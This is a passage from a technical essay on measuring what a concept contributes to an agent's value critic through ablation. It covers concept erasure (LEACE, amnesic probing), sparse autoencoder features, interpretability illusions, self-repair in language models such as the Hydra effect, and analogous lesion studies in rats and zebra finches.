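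Luo and colleagues suggest giving the diffusion model the clean state as an extra input. For ablation, the model would also need input specifying which concept must stay absent. Their model handles each position in the text separately, and they applied it mainly to one layer, so it could miss a contradiction between two parts of a plan stored in different places.

A correction can also change the score by itself. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, applied the method to a model of protein sequences. They found that the correction shifted properties such as electric charge even without steering, so they subtracted that shift from their steering results. A researcher who corrects an ablated plan should also correct the original plan in the same way and compare the two scores.

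Hinjos and Urcelay also found that although one correction made a steered state look normal again, the realism didn't last. After 30 rounds of rewriting parts of the protein, with a correction each time, the finished sequences produced internal states no more realistic than those from uncorrected steering. Hinjos and Urcelay attribute this to the rewriting procedure rather than the diffusion model. This problem wouldn't affect a critic that scores a corrected plan once, but it might affect an agent that keeps reasoning from the corrected state.

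### Letting the agent's world-model fill the gap

A brain-like agent would already have a model of what goes with what, because it builds its plans from a world-model. A researcher might hold "not paying" fixed and have the world-model redraw the rest of the plan, or hold everything else fixed and have it redraw the concept by predicting whether the plan includes a payment. This would avoid training a separate generative model, and the world-model would stay up to date as the agent learned. The completed plans would also resemble thoughts that the critic regularly scores.

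The completion may introduce something that the critic values in its own right. Suppose the plain critic also gives 4 for a friend's company and −10 for being arrested. Three ways of completing the plan without paying are:

| Completed plan | Score | Attribution of paying |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves without cake | 0 | 5 |
| A friend comes along and buys the cake | 6.5 | −1.5 |
| The agent takes the cake and is arrested | −7.5 | 12.5 |

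This critic has no aversion to theft itself, yet its 12.5 matches the gated critic's result from ordinary ablation. The researcher should therefore report each completion with its score. Subtracting the friend's 4 would not work in general, because with a trained critic the researcher would first have to measure what the friend contributes, which is the original problem. The researcher should also collect completions before valence can filter any out. An agent that discards unpleasant thoughts might keep only the friend, which would make paying appear to lower the plan's value.

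The world-model may also be wrong. Perhaps nobody in this town would call the police over a cake. The attribution of 12.5 would then be a poor guide to what would happen if the agent didn't pay, but a good guide to the agent's choice, because the agent plans with the same false belief and would leave the cake if its card failed. Once it learned that no arrest follows, the completed plan would contain only the cake and score 2.5, and the attribution of paying would fall from 12.5 to 2.5 without any change in the critic. The agent would then steal the cake if its card failed, which a researcher who had read the 12.5 as a lasting aversion to theft would not expect.

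## Make sure the concept is gone and its neighbours are not

In the examples so far, each concept had its own number, so a researcher could change paying without changing cake. Trained networks rarely separate concepts this way. A concept is usually a direction in the network's internal state, meaning a pattern of activity across many units, and two concepts' patterns can overlap. The network may also store the same information in several places.

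An ablation can go wrong in two ways, whatever the replacement value. Incomplete removal leaves information about the concept that the critic can still use, which tends to make the attribution too small. Collateral removal also takes away part of other concepts, so the attribution includes some of their value.

### How much an overlapping concept shrinks

Suppose that cake and paying are arrows of length 1, c and p, with an angle θ between them. A plan with strengths C and P is then the state h = Cc + Pp. The simplest way to remove paying is to project it out:

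h′ = h − (h · p)p

The dot product h · p measures how far the state extends along p. For the plan with both concepts it is 1 + cos θ, where the 1 comes from paying and the cos θ from cake. The projection therefore subtracts part of cake along with paying. Applied to an arrow for cake alone, it would leave only sin θ of the arrow's length. If the plain critic adds 2.5 for each unit of either concept, the value attributed to paying becomes 2.5(1 + cos θ) instead of 2.5.

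| Angle between the concepts | Length left of cake | Attribution of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 3.75 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 4.27 |
| 30° | 0.50 | 4.67 |

Two random directions in 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 small's internal state, typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so unrelated concepts hardly interfere. The directions of related concepts may be much closer together.

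A researcher who knows both directions can avoid the error by measuring paying along a line perpendicular to cake and then subtracting that amount of p. This oblique projection leaves exactly c, and gives an attribution of 2.5, at every angle between the two directions. But in practice, the researcher would need to know the direction of every neighbour worth protecting.

### Erasing everything a linear probe can find

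Concept erasure starts from labelled examples instead of a known direction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict a concept from the network's internal state. They projected out the directions the probe used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they ran the rest of the network from the edited state and measured how its behaviour changed.

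They applied this to BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, with two controls. One removed the same number of random directions. The other restored the erased labels and retrained the model's output layer, to see whether losing the labels explained the damage.

Erasing broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, meant removing 264 directions and cut word accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing random directions instead cut accuracy only to 89.7%, and returning the part-of-speech labels restored it fully. Erasing grammatical dependencies meant removing 738 directions, nearly the whole state. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing random directions also cut it sharply, to 12.3%, and returning the dependency labels raised it only to 73.8%. Elazar and colleagues conclude that this erasure had removed unrelated features too. Probes could detect with 85% accuracy where phrases began,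 yet erasing that information did no harm, so a network can hold information that a given task doesn't use.

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated projections with one formula. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when the average state is the same for every value of the concept, or equivalently when the state and the concept have zero covariance. Among all the linear edits that achieve this, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) changes the states least:

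edited state = x − W⁺QW(x − average state)

Here W rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, Q projects onto the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The result is usually an oblique projection. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that ordinary projection gives the same result when the data have zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlations.

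LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT. The older method removed 360 and still left some of the information. Its effect was greatest at layer 6, whereas LEACE's was greatest at layer 11, so a researcher using the older method would have drawn a different conclusion about where BERT uses parts of speech.

The method also erases the concept from every layer in turn, so that later layers can't use surviving copies. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this raised prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69, but another erasure method, which ignores correlations between features, raised it to 3.24. *LEACE* attributes the extra error to unintended damage to other information.

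### Why complete erasure can take the neighbours too

Overlapping directions are not a problem for LEACE, but correlated concepts are. Suppose cake and paying occur equally often and have correlation ρ across plans. Putting their arrows into the formula shows that LEACE subtracts

(P − average P)(p + ρc)

For each unit of paying that LEACE removes, it also removes ρ units of cake. If the two concepts are uncorrelated, it sets paying to its average and leaves cake alone, whatever the angle between their directions. In the bakery agent's training ρ is 1, so LEACE turns both plans into their average, with cake and paying at 0.5. Every critic we have fitted to the bakery record gives this state a value of 2.5, so paying gets an attribution of 2.5 even when V = 5C.

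LEACE has to remove the variation in cake too, because a probe could infer paying from any that remained. When cake predicts paying, no method can erase all information about paying and leave cake untouched. A researcher who wants to remove paying but keep cake should therefore expect a probe to still detect paying, though it may only be inferring it from cake.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes SPLINCE, a variant that blocks linear probes while preserving the state's covariance with a chosen label. This could protect a neighbouring concept that is only partly correlated with the target, but it can't protect one that always accompanies it.

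The guarantee also covers only linear probes. Suppose a unit is 0 when a plan doesn't include paying, and 1 or −1 equally often when it does. The unit's average is 0 either way, so no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. But a critic can compute the unit's absolute value with two ReLUs, and that value shows exactly which plans include paying. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear predictor without damaging the state, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

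### Probes that learn the wrong direction

A method that removes what a probe finds works only if the probe has found the right concept. In the bakery, a probe trained to separate the two training plans by the widest margin gives cake and paying equal weight, even if their arrows are perpendicular. Projecting out the probe's direction therefore removes both concepts. The score of V = 5C drops from 5 to 0, and cake's whole value is wrongly attributed to paying.

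Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that much weaker correlations can cause the same problem. They assume the concept has its own features, separate from those for the main task, which alone identify it with 100% accuracy. Even so, a probe trained for the widest margin will use the task's features if they help with the few examples closest to the boundary. The first projection then mixes the concept with the task, and later projections can't undo this. With enough steps, the method can erase the entire state.

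To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers that didn't use the concept, so a correct removal should not have changed them. One classifier detected number words in a sentence, and the concept to remove was sentence length. Repeated projection eventually reduced its accuracy to chance. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. When length and label agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to fall at iteration 27, but by then the removal had made the classifier depend on length, so that changing the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

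A researcher using amnesic probing would take the fall in accuracy as evidence that the classifier had used length. This casts doubt on the BERT results for parts of speech. A slanted probe removes useful directions more often than chance does, so the control with random directions can't rule out the error. Kumar and colleagues recommend running a removal method on a classifier known not to use the concept. A researcher could do the same with a simple artificial critic.

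### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, so a researcher can look for one that corresponds to paying and subtract it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found that subtracting features removed concepts more selectively than editing a language model's own neurons. A feature may still represent more than one concept.

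Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an autoencoder with room for one feature on data that had two, the second of which occurred only alongside the first. The learned feature combined them, with about a quarter as much of the second as of the first, because this reduced the error in rebuilding the data. Removing such a feature to ablate one concept also damages the other. Wider autoencoders mix features less, but none of those that Chanin and colleagues trained on language models, with up to 65,536 features, avoided it completely.

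More width worsens another problem, called absorption. A feature for "cities in the USA" may fail to activate for New York and Detroit because more specific features activate instead. A "paying" feature could similarly fail to activate whenever the agent pays by card. Ablating it would then change nothing in those plans, and the researcher might conclude that paying doesn't affect the critic's estimate.

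An autoencoder also fails to rebuild part of the state. Subtracting features leaves that part in place, and it may still contain information about the concept. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used an autoencoder for Google's Gemma-2-9B that had a normalised reconstruction error of 0.21.

Tiwari and colleagues told a model to answer factual questions falsely. They ranked features once by how closely they aligned with a truth probe and once by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. The two top-16 lists had only 2 features in common. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists reversed the model's answer in 13% of cases, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. But the probe-only features changed the probe's reading about five times as much as the shared ones did. A fall in a probe's reading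 is therefore weak evidence that the critic has lost the concept.

Better selection can make an ablation quite specific. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), removing nine features involved in learning a task from examples in the prompt cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Each ablation restored the autoencoder's original reconstruction error, so that error can't explain the drop. *ESSI* (2026), which removes concepts from image generators, checks the edited layer with a probe that reads the raw state instead of the autoencoder's features. It also checks the finished images, because later layers or the text prompt can restore the concept.

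### A cue that has already spread

Even a perfect removal can fail if it is made at too late a layer. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied this in image classifiers that use misleading cues, such as the water behind a bird. For each image, they made a matched copy without the cue and ran both through the classifier. Then, for each layer separately, they replaced the states at the cue's original location with those from the copy, left the layer's other states unchanged and let the classifier finish.

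They took two measurements at each layer. Locality is the share of the difference between the two runs that still lies where the cue was. Withdrawability is the share of the cue's effect on the class score that the replacement undoes:

withdrawability = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cue)

A value near 1 means the local replacement works as well as removing the cue from the image, and a value near 0 means it has almost no effect. Wang and Lu use "lock-in" to mean a fall in withdrawability that persists over several layers.

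| Images and classifier | Locality fell first | Stable lock-in | Median depth at lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 61% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 57% |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 66% |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 62% |

In most cases, information about the cue spread to other locations while a local replacement could still undo the cue's effect. After a later point, called lock-in, the replacement no longer worked. The best layer for a correction came before lock-in in 83.4–91.0% of cases. Correcting there raised accuracy on the hardest group of images by 6.1–8.6 percentage points more than the best correction after lock-in.

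Some of the lock-in follows from how the classifiers work. ViT-B/16, a transformer, normally computes its answer from a global token, which has no location in the image. Wang and Lu leave such tokens out of the replacement, so replacing the other tokens near the end of the network can hardly change the answer. ResNet-50 has no global token, so its results are better evidence that cues spread. Lock-in means only that an edit at the cue's original location can no longer undo its effect, not that the effect is permanent.

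This makes an attribution of zero ambiguous for a critic. If a researcher ablates the concept of paying two-thirds of the way through the critic's layers and the score doesn't change, the score may not depend on paying, or the ablation may have missed information that earlier layers had already passed on. Repeating the ablation at earlier layers helps distinguish these cases. If the score changes only when the concept is ablated early, the later ablation didn't fully remove it.

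### The dispute over dormant directions

An edit can also appear to control a concept at a place where the network doesn't use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

Unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit h₂ could change the output but is dormant, since it is always 0. If we run the network on 1 and patch in the value from a run on 5, along the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the run on 5. This direction therefore appears to carry the input, although the network normally sends the input through h₃. The patch has this effect because the difference in h₁ between the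 two runs activates h₂.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the name-completion task. They used DAS to find a direction that carried the order of the two names. Patching along it in one MLP layer removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but only 13.5% after they took out the part of the direction that couldn't affect the layer's output. Patching the entire layer strengthened the preference by 8%. They conclude that the patch had created a pathway instead of finding one. A direction in the residual stream, the running total that all the layers add to, passed the same tests. The corresponding figures were 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6%. A figure above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

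In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which some of them had developed. They apply the test to h₃, the unit that supposedly carries the signal in the small network. Patching h₃ from 1 to 5 gives an output of 5, but only 1.8 if they first remove the part of its direction that can't affect the output. The test removes 80% of the effect, so the correct answer would fail it too. They add that networks have no privileged set of directions, and regard the supposed illusions as facts about how networks represent information. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the labels in this example were artificial, since rotating the hidden state swaps the roles of the directions.

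Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP patch changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift in preference matters even if the answer stays the same, because several components may contribute to the answer. Still, both groups find the name order in the residual stream, and neither thinks this MLP layer normally supplies much of it.

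For a critic, the 46.7% matters more than the 4.2%, because an attribution measures a change in score. The objection from the small network weakens the test that splits a direction in two, but it doesn't explain why patching one direction in GPT-2 had a large effect when patching the whole layer had none. A researcher who finds a "paying" direction by searching should also compare patching that direction with patching the whole component. If replacing the whole component leaves the score unchanged, the attribution along that direction probably doesn't describe how the critic normally scores paying. Two real effects within the component could instead be cancelling, which Makelov and colleagues acknowledge but consider unlikely to be common.

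### The feeling a concept leaves behind

In a brain-like agent, some of what a concept contributes may survive ablation as a feeling. Byrnes explains in *Valence series 1. Introduction* that the thought generator receives a copy of the valence signal as a sensory input, alongside sights and sounds. It learns to predict this input, so an agent that imagines a situation can also imagine the valence it would feel there. The imagined valence is part of the thought and can affect the thought's real valence.

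Imagined and real valence can differ a lot. Someone who imagines being "so incredibly angry" may be only mildly angry, with a slightly raised heart rate and a slightly flushed face. A researcher who wants the score must therefore read the real valence, or the valence guess, and treat the imagined valence as another part of the plan.

In the café plan, coffee, walking and paying contribute 6, −1 and −2. Suppose the agent also imagines how the outing will feel. The thought of enjoying the coffee adds 1.5 to the score and the thought of parting with the money subtracts 1, so the plan scores 3.5. Ablating paying can then give three results:

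| What the researcher removes | New score | Attribution of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Paying only | 5.5 | −2 |
| Paying and the feeling it evoked | 6.5 | −3 |
| Paying and all imagined valence | 5 | −1.5 |

The −2 is correct for the direct effect of paying, with feelings held fixed. If the researcher also wants to include the reluctance that paying evokes, the removal is incomplete. Clearing all imagined valence also removes the pleasure of the coffee, and brings the attribution closer to zero than either other answer.

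Removing only the reluctance may be difficult. If the agent represents imagined valence as a single signal, that signal gives only the net contribution of 0.5, so the researcher would have to know how much paying contributes before subtracting it. Silencing the concept of paying before the world-model predicts the feeling would avoid the subtraction, but only if the agent hasn't already formed the feeling in an earlier thought about the money.

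## Allow for parts that compensate after the removal

Even when an ablation removes exactly the right concept, other parts of the system may respond in a way that hides the loss. Compensation is the gap between a component's direct effect in the intact system and the total effect of ablating it, when later parts are free to respond:

compensation = direct effect − total effect

Suppose a plan to visit a friend includes two ways of getting there, a bus worth 3 and a bicycle worth 2. The critic scores the plan by the better option, so the plan scores 3, all of it from the bus.

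| Removed | New score | Cost of the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 2 | 1 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 3 |

The bus has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 1, so the bicycle compensates for 2 points. A researcher who ablated one concept at a time would attribute 1 point to the bus and 0 to the bicycle, which leaves most of the plan's score unexplained.

Both numbers for the bus are correct. The 1 is the predicted fall in the score if the bus were unavailable, and the 3 is how much of the present score comes from the bus. Confusing them could be dangerous. Suppose a critic penalises only the worst fault in a plan, and subtracts 5 for either lying or breaking a promise. If a plan involves both, removing the lie leaves the score unchanged, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the critic doesn't penalise lying.

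### How researchers found self-repair

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each layer, they measured how much its output added directly to the logit of the model's top answer, where a logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities. They then replaced the layer's output with outputs from other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

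"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the top answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect. The researchers had expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers also offset part of the loss. They normally lower the top answer's logit, but they lowered it less once the attention layer that had raised it was gone. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

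DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so compensation can arise even when no parts are deliberately removed during training. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that components sometimes break during ordinary training, which would favour networks that still work without them, but they did not test this.

Rushing and Nanda followed this up in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) by ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families. In their example, a head's direct effect is to add 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the self-repair is 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes the logit rose after the ablation because later parts more than made up for the loss. At other times it fell by more than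 the direct effect, which they call downstream breakage.

Some of the repair came from layer normalisation, which divides the network's internal state by a number proportional to the state's size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number and grow. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the rest grows by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as only a rough guide.

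A few neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output also contributed. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both amounts, so the logit falls by 0.3. The formula gives a compensation of 0.7, although no other part has taken over the head's function. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron often made up for at least a tenth of the tested head's direct effect.

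### Backups and counterweights

The bicycle is a backup, which contributes nothing until the bus is gone. A neuron that cancels part of a head's output is a counterweight, and it is active before anyone ablates anything. One ablation can't tell them apart. Imagine another critic that gives the visit 2 points for seeing the friend and 3 for the bus, but subtracts two-thirds of the bus's value because buses are crowded. This plan also scores 3 with the bus and 2 without it. Lowering the bus's value in steps shows the difference:

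| Value of the bus | Critic with a backup | Critic with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |

With a backup, the score falls until the bicycle becomes the better option and then stays level, while with a counterweight it falls in a straight line.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) ran this kind of test on four language models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, while the models judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict's strength. The researchers changed these neurons' values in steps, from their values on one statement to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how the contributions of later components changed. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably. As the main neurons'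 signal weakened, 52 of the 68 supported the verdict more or opposed it less, while the other 16 weakened too. Straight lines fitted to three steps predicted the responses at the steps in between fairly well.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of an existing opposition. They concede that other smooth curves might fit as well, and they studied only one task in these four models. They also picked the 81 components for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

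This kind of opposition is common even when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, layers partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. The reversal weakened almost linearly as they scaled down the previous layer's contribution. When they removed it entirely, the next layer instead wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution, most strongly in the early layers. GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so self-repair in GPT-2 may be a poor guide to newer models.

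The best-documented backups are nevertheless in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads copy the right name to the output in the name-completion task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that ablating all three lowers the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads raise their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Even these backups were partly active before the ablation, and Ahmad and colleagues found straight-line responses in seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit. Real components may therefore fall between the two critics in the table.

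The total effect is the better measure of what a component contributes when the compensating part is a counterweight, because a counterweight already opposes the component in the intact system. When the compensating part is a backup, the total effect understates how much the present score depends on the component.

### When the compensation is itself an artifact

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models were repairing themselves intentionally. After finding that normalisation played a role, they suspected that many cases of self-repair might be side effects of forcing a network into states that no input would produce. Zero ablation is especially likely to force a network into such states. Zeroing the output of one head in a small Pythia model shrank the internal state on every token they examined, while resampling the output shrank it on 91%.

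A replacement can also add a signal as well as remove one. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 4, is neutral between the two. Setting the neuron to 0 puts it 4 below the midpoint, while the false statement puts it only 1 below. Later components may then be responding to an extreme signal for "false" (a form of spoofing) rather than to the loss of the signal for "true".

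Changing the component in small steps can help separate artifacts from normal behaviour. Compensation that begins within the component's natural range is probably part of how the network usually works, but compensation that appears only beyond that range is more likely to be an artifact.

Researchers can also hold the normalisation fixed. When Gong and colleagues did this, the backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their importance. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. This is perhaps because swapping one natural value for another doesn't necessarily shrink the state.

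Another control is to remove something else that does equal damage. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads whose removal disturbed GPT-2 about as much as removing the three name-copying heads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, removing these sets scored 0.40 on average at revealing the known backups, compared with about 0.94 for removing the name-copying heads. The backups' response therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much the removal disturbs the network.

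Running the network without any ablation gives the most direct evidence. Rushing and Nanda observed that the backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text. For the critic, a researcher could look for training plans with a bicycle but no bus and check whether they scored 2. If there are none, the critic may not have been trained to give the bicycle alone a 2.

### Sudden and lasting removal in animals

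In a brain, the effect of a removal also depends on when someone measures it. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing a small part of the motor cortex with a drug severely disrupted the skill in all five rats they tested. Yet rats with larger, permanent lesions of the motor cortex had kept the skill when tested five to ten days later. In one rat that underwent both procedures, the drug disrupted its movements, but a later lesion had no visible effect when the researchers tested it after 10 days.

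Zebra finches showed the same discrepancy. Silencing Nif, a brain area that sends signals to the song-control area HVC, made adult birds' songs resemble young birds' first attempts. But after permanent lesions of Nif, the songs were close to normal when the birds resumed singing two days later. To see what happened in between, the researchers recorded from HVC in four birds after destroying Nif on one side. HVC's activity dropped sharply, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. The songs returned to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity pattern by the third.

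Otchy and colleagues call Nif's role in singing permissive rather than instructive, because HVC needs Nif's input to function from moment to moment but doesn't get essential information about the song from it. Suddenly silencing Nif made its role look larger than it was because it disrupted HVC, a healthy area downstream, much like downstream breakage in a language model. In a computer simulation, HVC recovered once its neurons adjusted their sensitivity to compensate for the missing input.

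*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that recovery can also mean another area has taken over. Monkeys have two areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. According to *Methods matter*, losing either one causes only temporary problems, but losing both causes lasting ones, as with the bus and the bicycle. Otchy and colleagues argue against a takeover because the animals regained their old movements without practice and HVC regained its old activity. Wolff and Ölveczky (2018), in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, caution more generally that such experiments are hard to interpret when functions are spread over large networks.

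A language model with fixed weights doesn't recover over time, so repeating an ablation a week later gives the same result. If an agent keeps learning, a measurement of its compensation can go out of date even if nobody has ablated anything in the meantime. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair for one of GPT-2's name-copying heads grew as the model trained further on the name-completion task.

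If a researcher leaves the bus ablated while the agent learns, the agent may get better at cycling until the bicycle is worth 2.8. Restoring the bus would then add only 0.2. Rewards would also correct the critic's untrained scores for plans without a bus, but the researcher would then be measuring a different critic. To measure the original critic, they can ablate the bus in a copy of the agent with learning switched off.

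### Scoring at once or after the thought settles

In Byrnes's account of a brain-like agent, the thought generator can also respond to an ablation. Suppose the agent is thinking only of taking the bus, though it knows that it owns a bicycle. A researcher who ablates the bus could read the valence guess at once or let the thought generator run until it settles on a thought. Some possible results are:

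| Reading | Thought | Score | Attribution of the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Visiting with no transport | 0 | 3 |
| Settled | Taking the bus after all | 3 | 0 |
| Settled | Cycling there | 2 | 1 |
| Settled | Staying at home with a book | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The thought generator may restore the bus because the rest of the thought, such as waiting at a stop with a ticket, suggests one. The attribution of 0 then means only that the ablation didn't last. Keeping the concept silenced throughout prevents this and makes the procedure similar to deliberately refilling the plan, but the agent may still abandon the visit. The brain discards thoughts with negative valence and searches for others, so settling tends to favour thoughts that score well, which makes the missing concept seem less valuable.

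After a thought is removed, the settled result can depend heavily on what replaces it. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which Trouche and colleagues silenced hippocampal cells that had been active in a place where animals received cocaine. A different set of cells became active, and the animals lost their preference for the place. The change in preference reflects both the silencing of the original cells and the activity of the new ones.

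Reading the score immediately after the removal avoids this, but the critic may never have learned to score a visit with no transport. In a living brain, researchers may also be unable to measure the score quickly enough. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* reports that when researchers silenced part of monkeys' motor cortex, neuronal activity in both hemispheres reorganised as soon as the movement problems began. Developers could pause an artificial agent and score the altered thought before the thought generator responds.

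The immediate score is useful for finding out what the bus contributes to this particular thought. The settled score is better for predicting what the agent will do when it can't think of the bus, provided the researcher also records which thought the agent settled on.

### Freeze, remove together and report both effects

Freezing holds later parts at the outputs they had in the intact system. If the bicycle's contribution stays at its original 0, removing the bus lowers the value by 3, which is the direct effect. But freezing everything downstream also blocks any influence that normally passes through those parts. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, so freezing everything after them would make them look useless. Freezing only the normalisation or the suspected backups is often better. When Gong and colleagues ablated the three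 name-copying heads and froze the eight backups, the preference for the right name fell by a further 0.57. Even so, freezing creates its own unfamiliar state, because the frozen parts continue as if the removed component were still there.

A joint ablation of two concepts requires four scores: one for the original plan, one with each concept removed separately, and one with both removed. In the bus example, removing both lowers the score by 3, while the separate removals lower it by 1 and 0, so the remaining 2 shows how far the concepts substitute for each other. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove that for some simple connections, changing one component at a time can't detect certain interactions, however many values one tries. They also measured an interaction in GPT-2 small, where changing an earlier head altered a name-copying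 head's effect by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run.

Testing every combination is impractical in a large plan, so Gong and colleagues measure each other component's effect twice, once with the component of interest present and once with it removed. For a plan with 20 concepts, this takes 40 scorings instead of more than a million. Removing the bicycle doesn't change the plan's value while the bus is present, but lowers it by 2 once the bus is gone, which identifies the bicycle as a backup. The method can miss a backup that has its own backup. If the plan also offers a taxi worth 2, removing either the bicycle or the taxi after the bus doesn't lower the value further, because the other remains. In tests on several mechanisms, the method's rankings agreed with direct measurements of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method is therefore more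 useful for finding possible backups than for measuring how much they compensate.

Researchers can also start with neither option and add one. Adding the bus raises the score by 3, and adding the bicycle raises it by 2. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the difference between the results of removing and adding a component equals its interaction with the rest of the system. For the bus, this difference is 1 − 3 = −2. In GPT-2 medium, the two methods' rankings of attention heads for name completion had a correlation of only 0.15. Adding a component reveals backups but misses components that work only in combination. For example, adding a bus ticket without a bus gives the ticket a value of 0, even though removing it would make the bus useless.

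A researcher should report both the direct effect of 3 and the total effect of 1, and identify the bicycle as the source of the difference. They should list the parts that changed even when the two effects are equal, because compensation in one part can cancel damage in another. If the bicycle restored 2 points but losing the bus also disrupted another part of the critic and lowered the value by 2, the total effect would be 3, the same as if nothing had compensated.

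## Rewrite the plan and let the system encode it again

Every ablation so far has edited the agent's internal activity. If the agent accepts plans as input, for example as text, a researcher can edit the plan instead and let the system build its own representation of the new version. There are four steps:

1. Write out the plan with the concept and score it.
2. Write a version that lacks the concept but still makes sense, and decide which other details may change.
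3. Run that version through the whole system, starting from the input.
4. Compare the two scores, or copy the concept's activity from the new run into the original run and score the result.

Suppose the bakery agent's critic takes text as input. We rewrite the plan "pick out a cake, pay and leave" as "pick out a cake and leave without paying", then compare the critic's scores for the two. We don't need to know where the network stores the concept of paying, so overlapping directions and leftover copies of the concept can't distort the result. Every layer also processes the same plan, so one part of the network can't represent a payment that another part lacks.

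Copying activity between the runs is the counterfactual ablation that Li and Janson used to check other methods. It requires finding the concept in the network, but a matched pair limits the contradictions because the copied activity can clash with the bakery plan only where the two plans differ. Activity from an unrelated plan, such as one about a parking fine, may clash with it in many ways.

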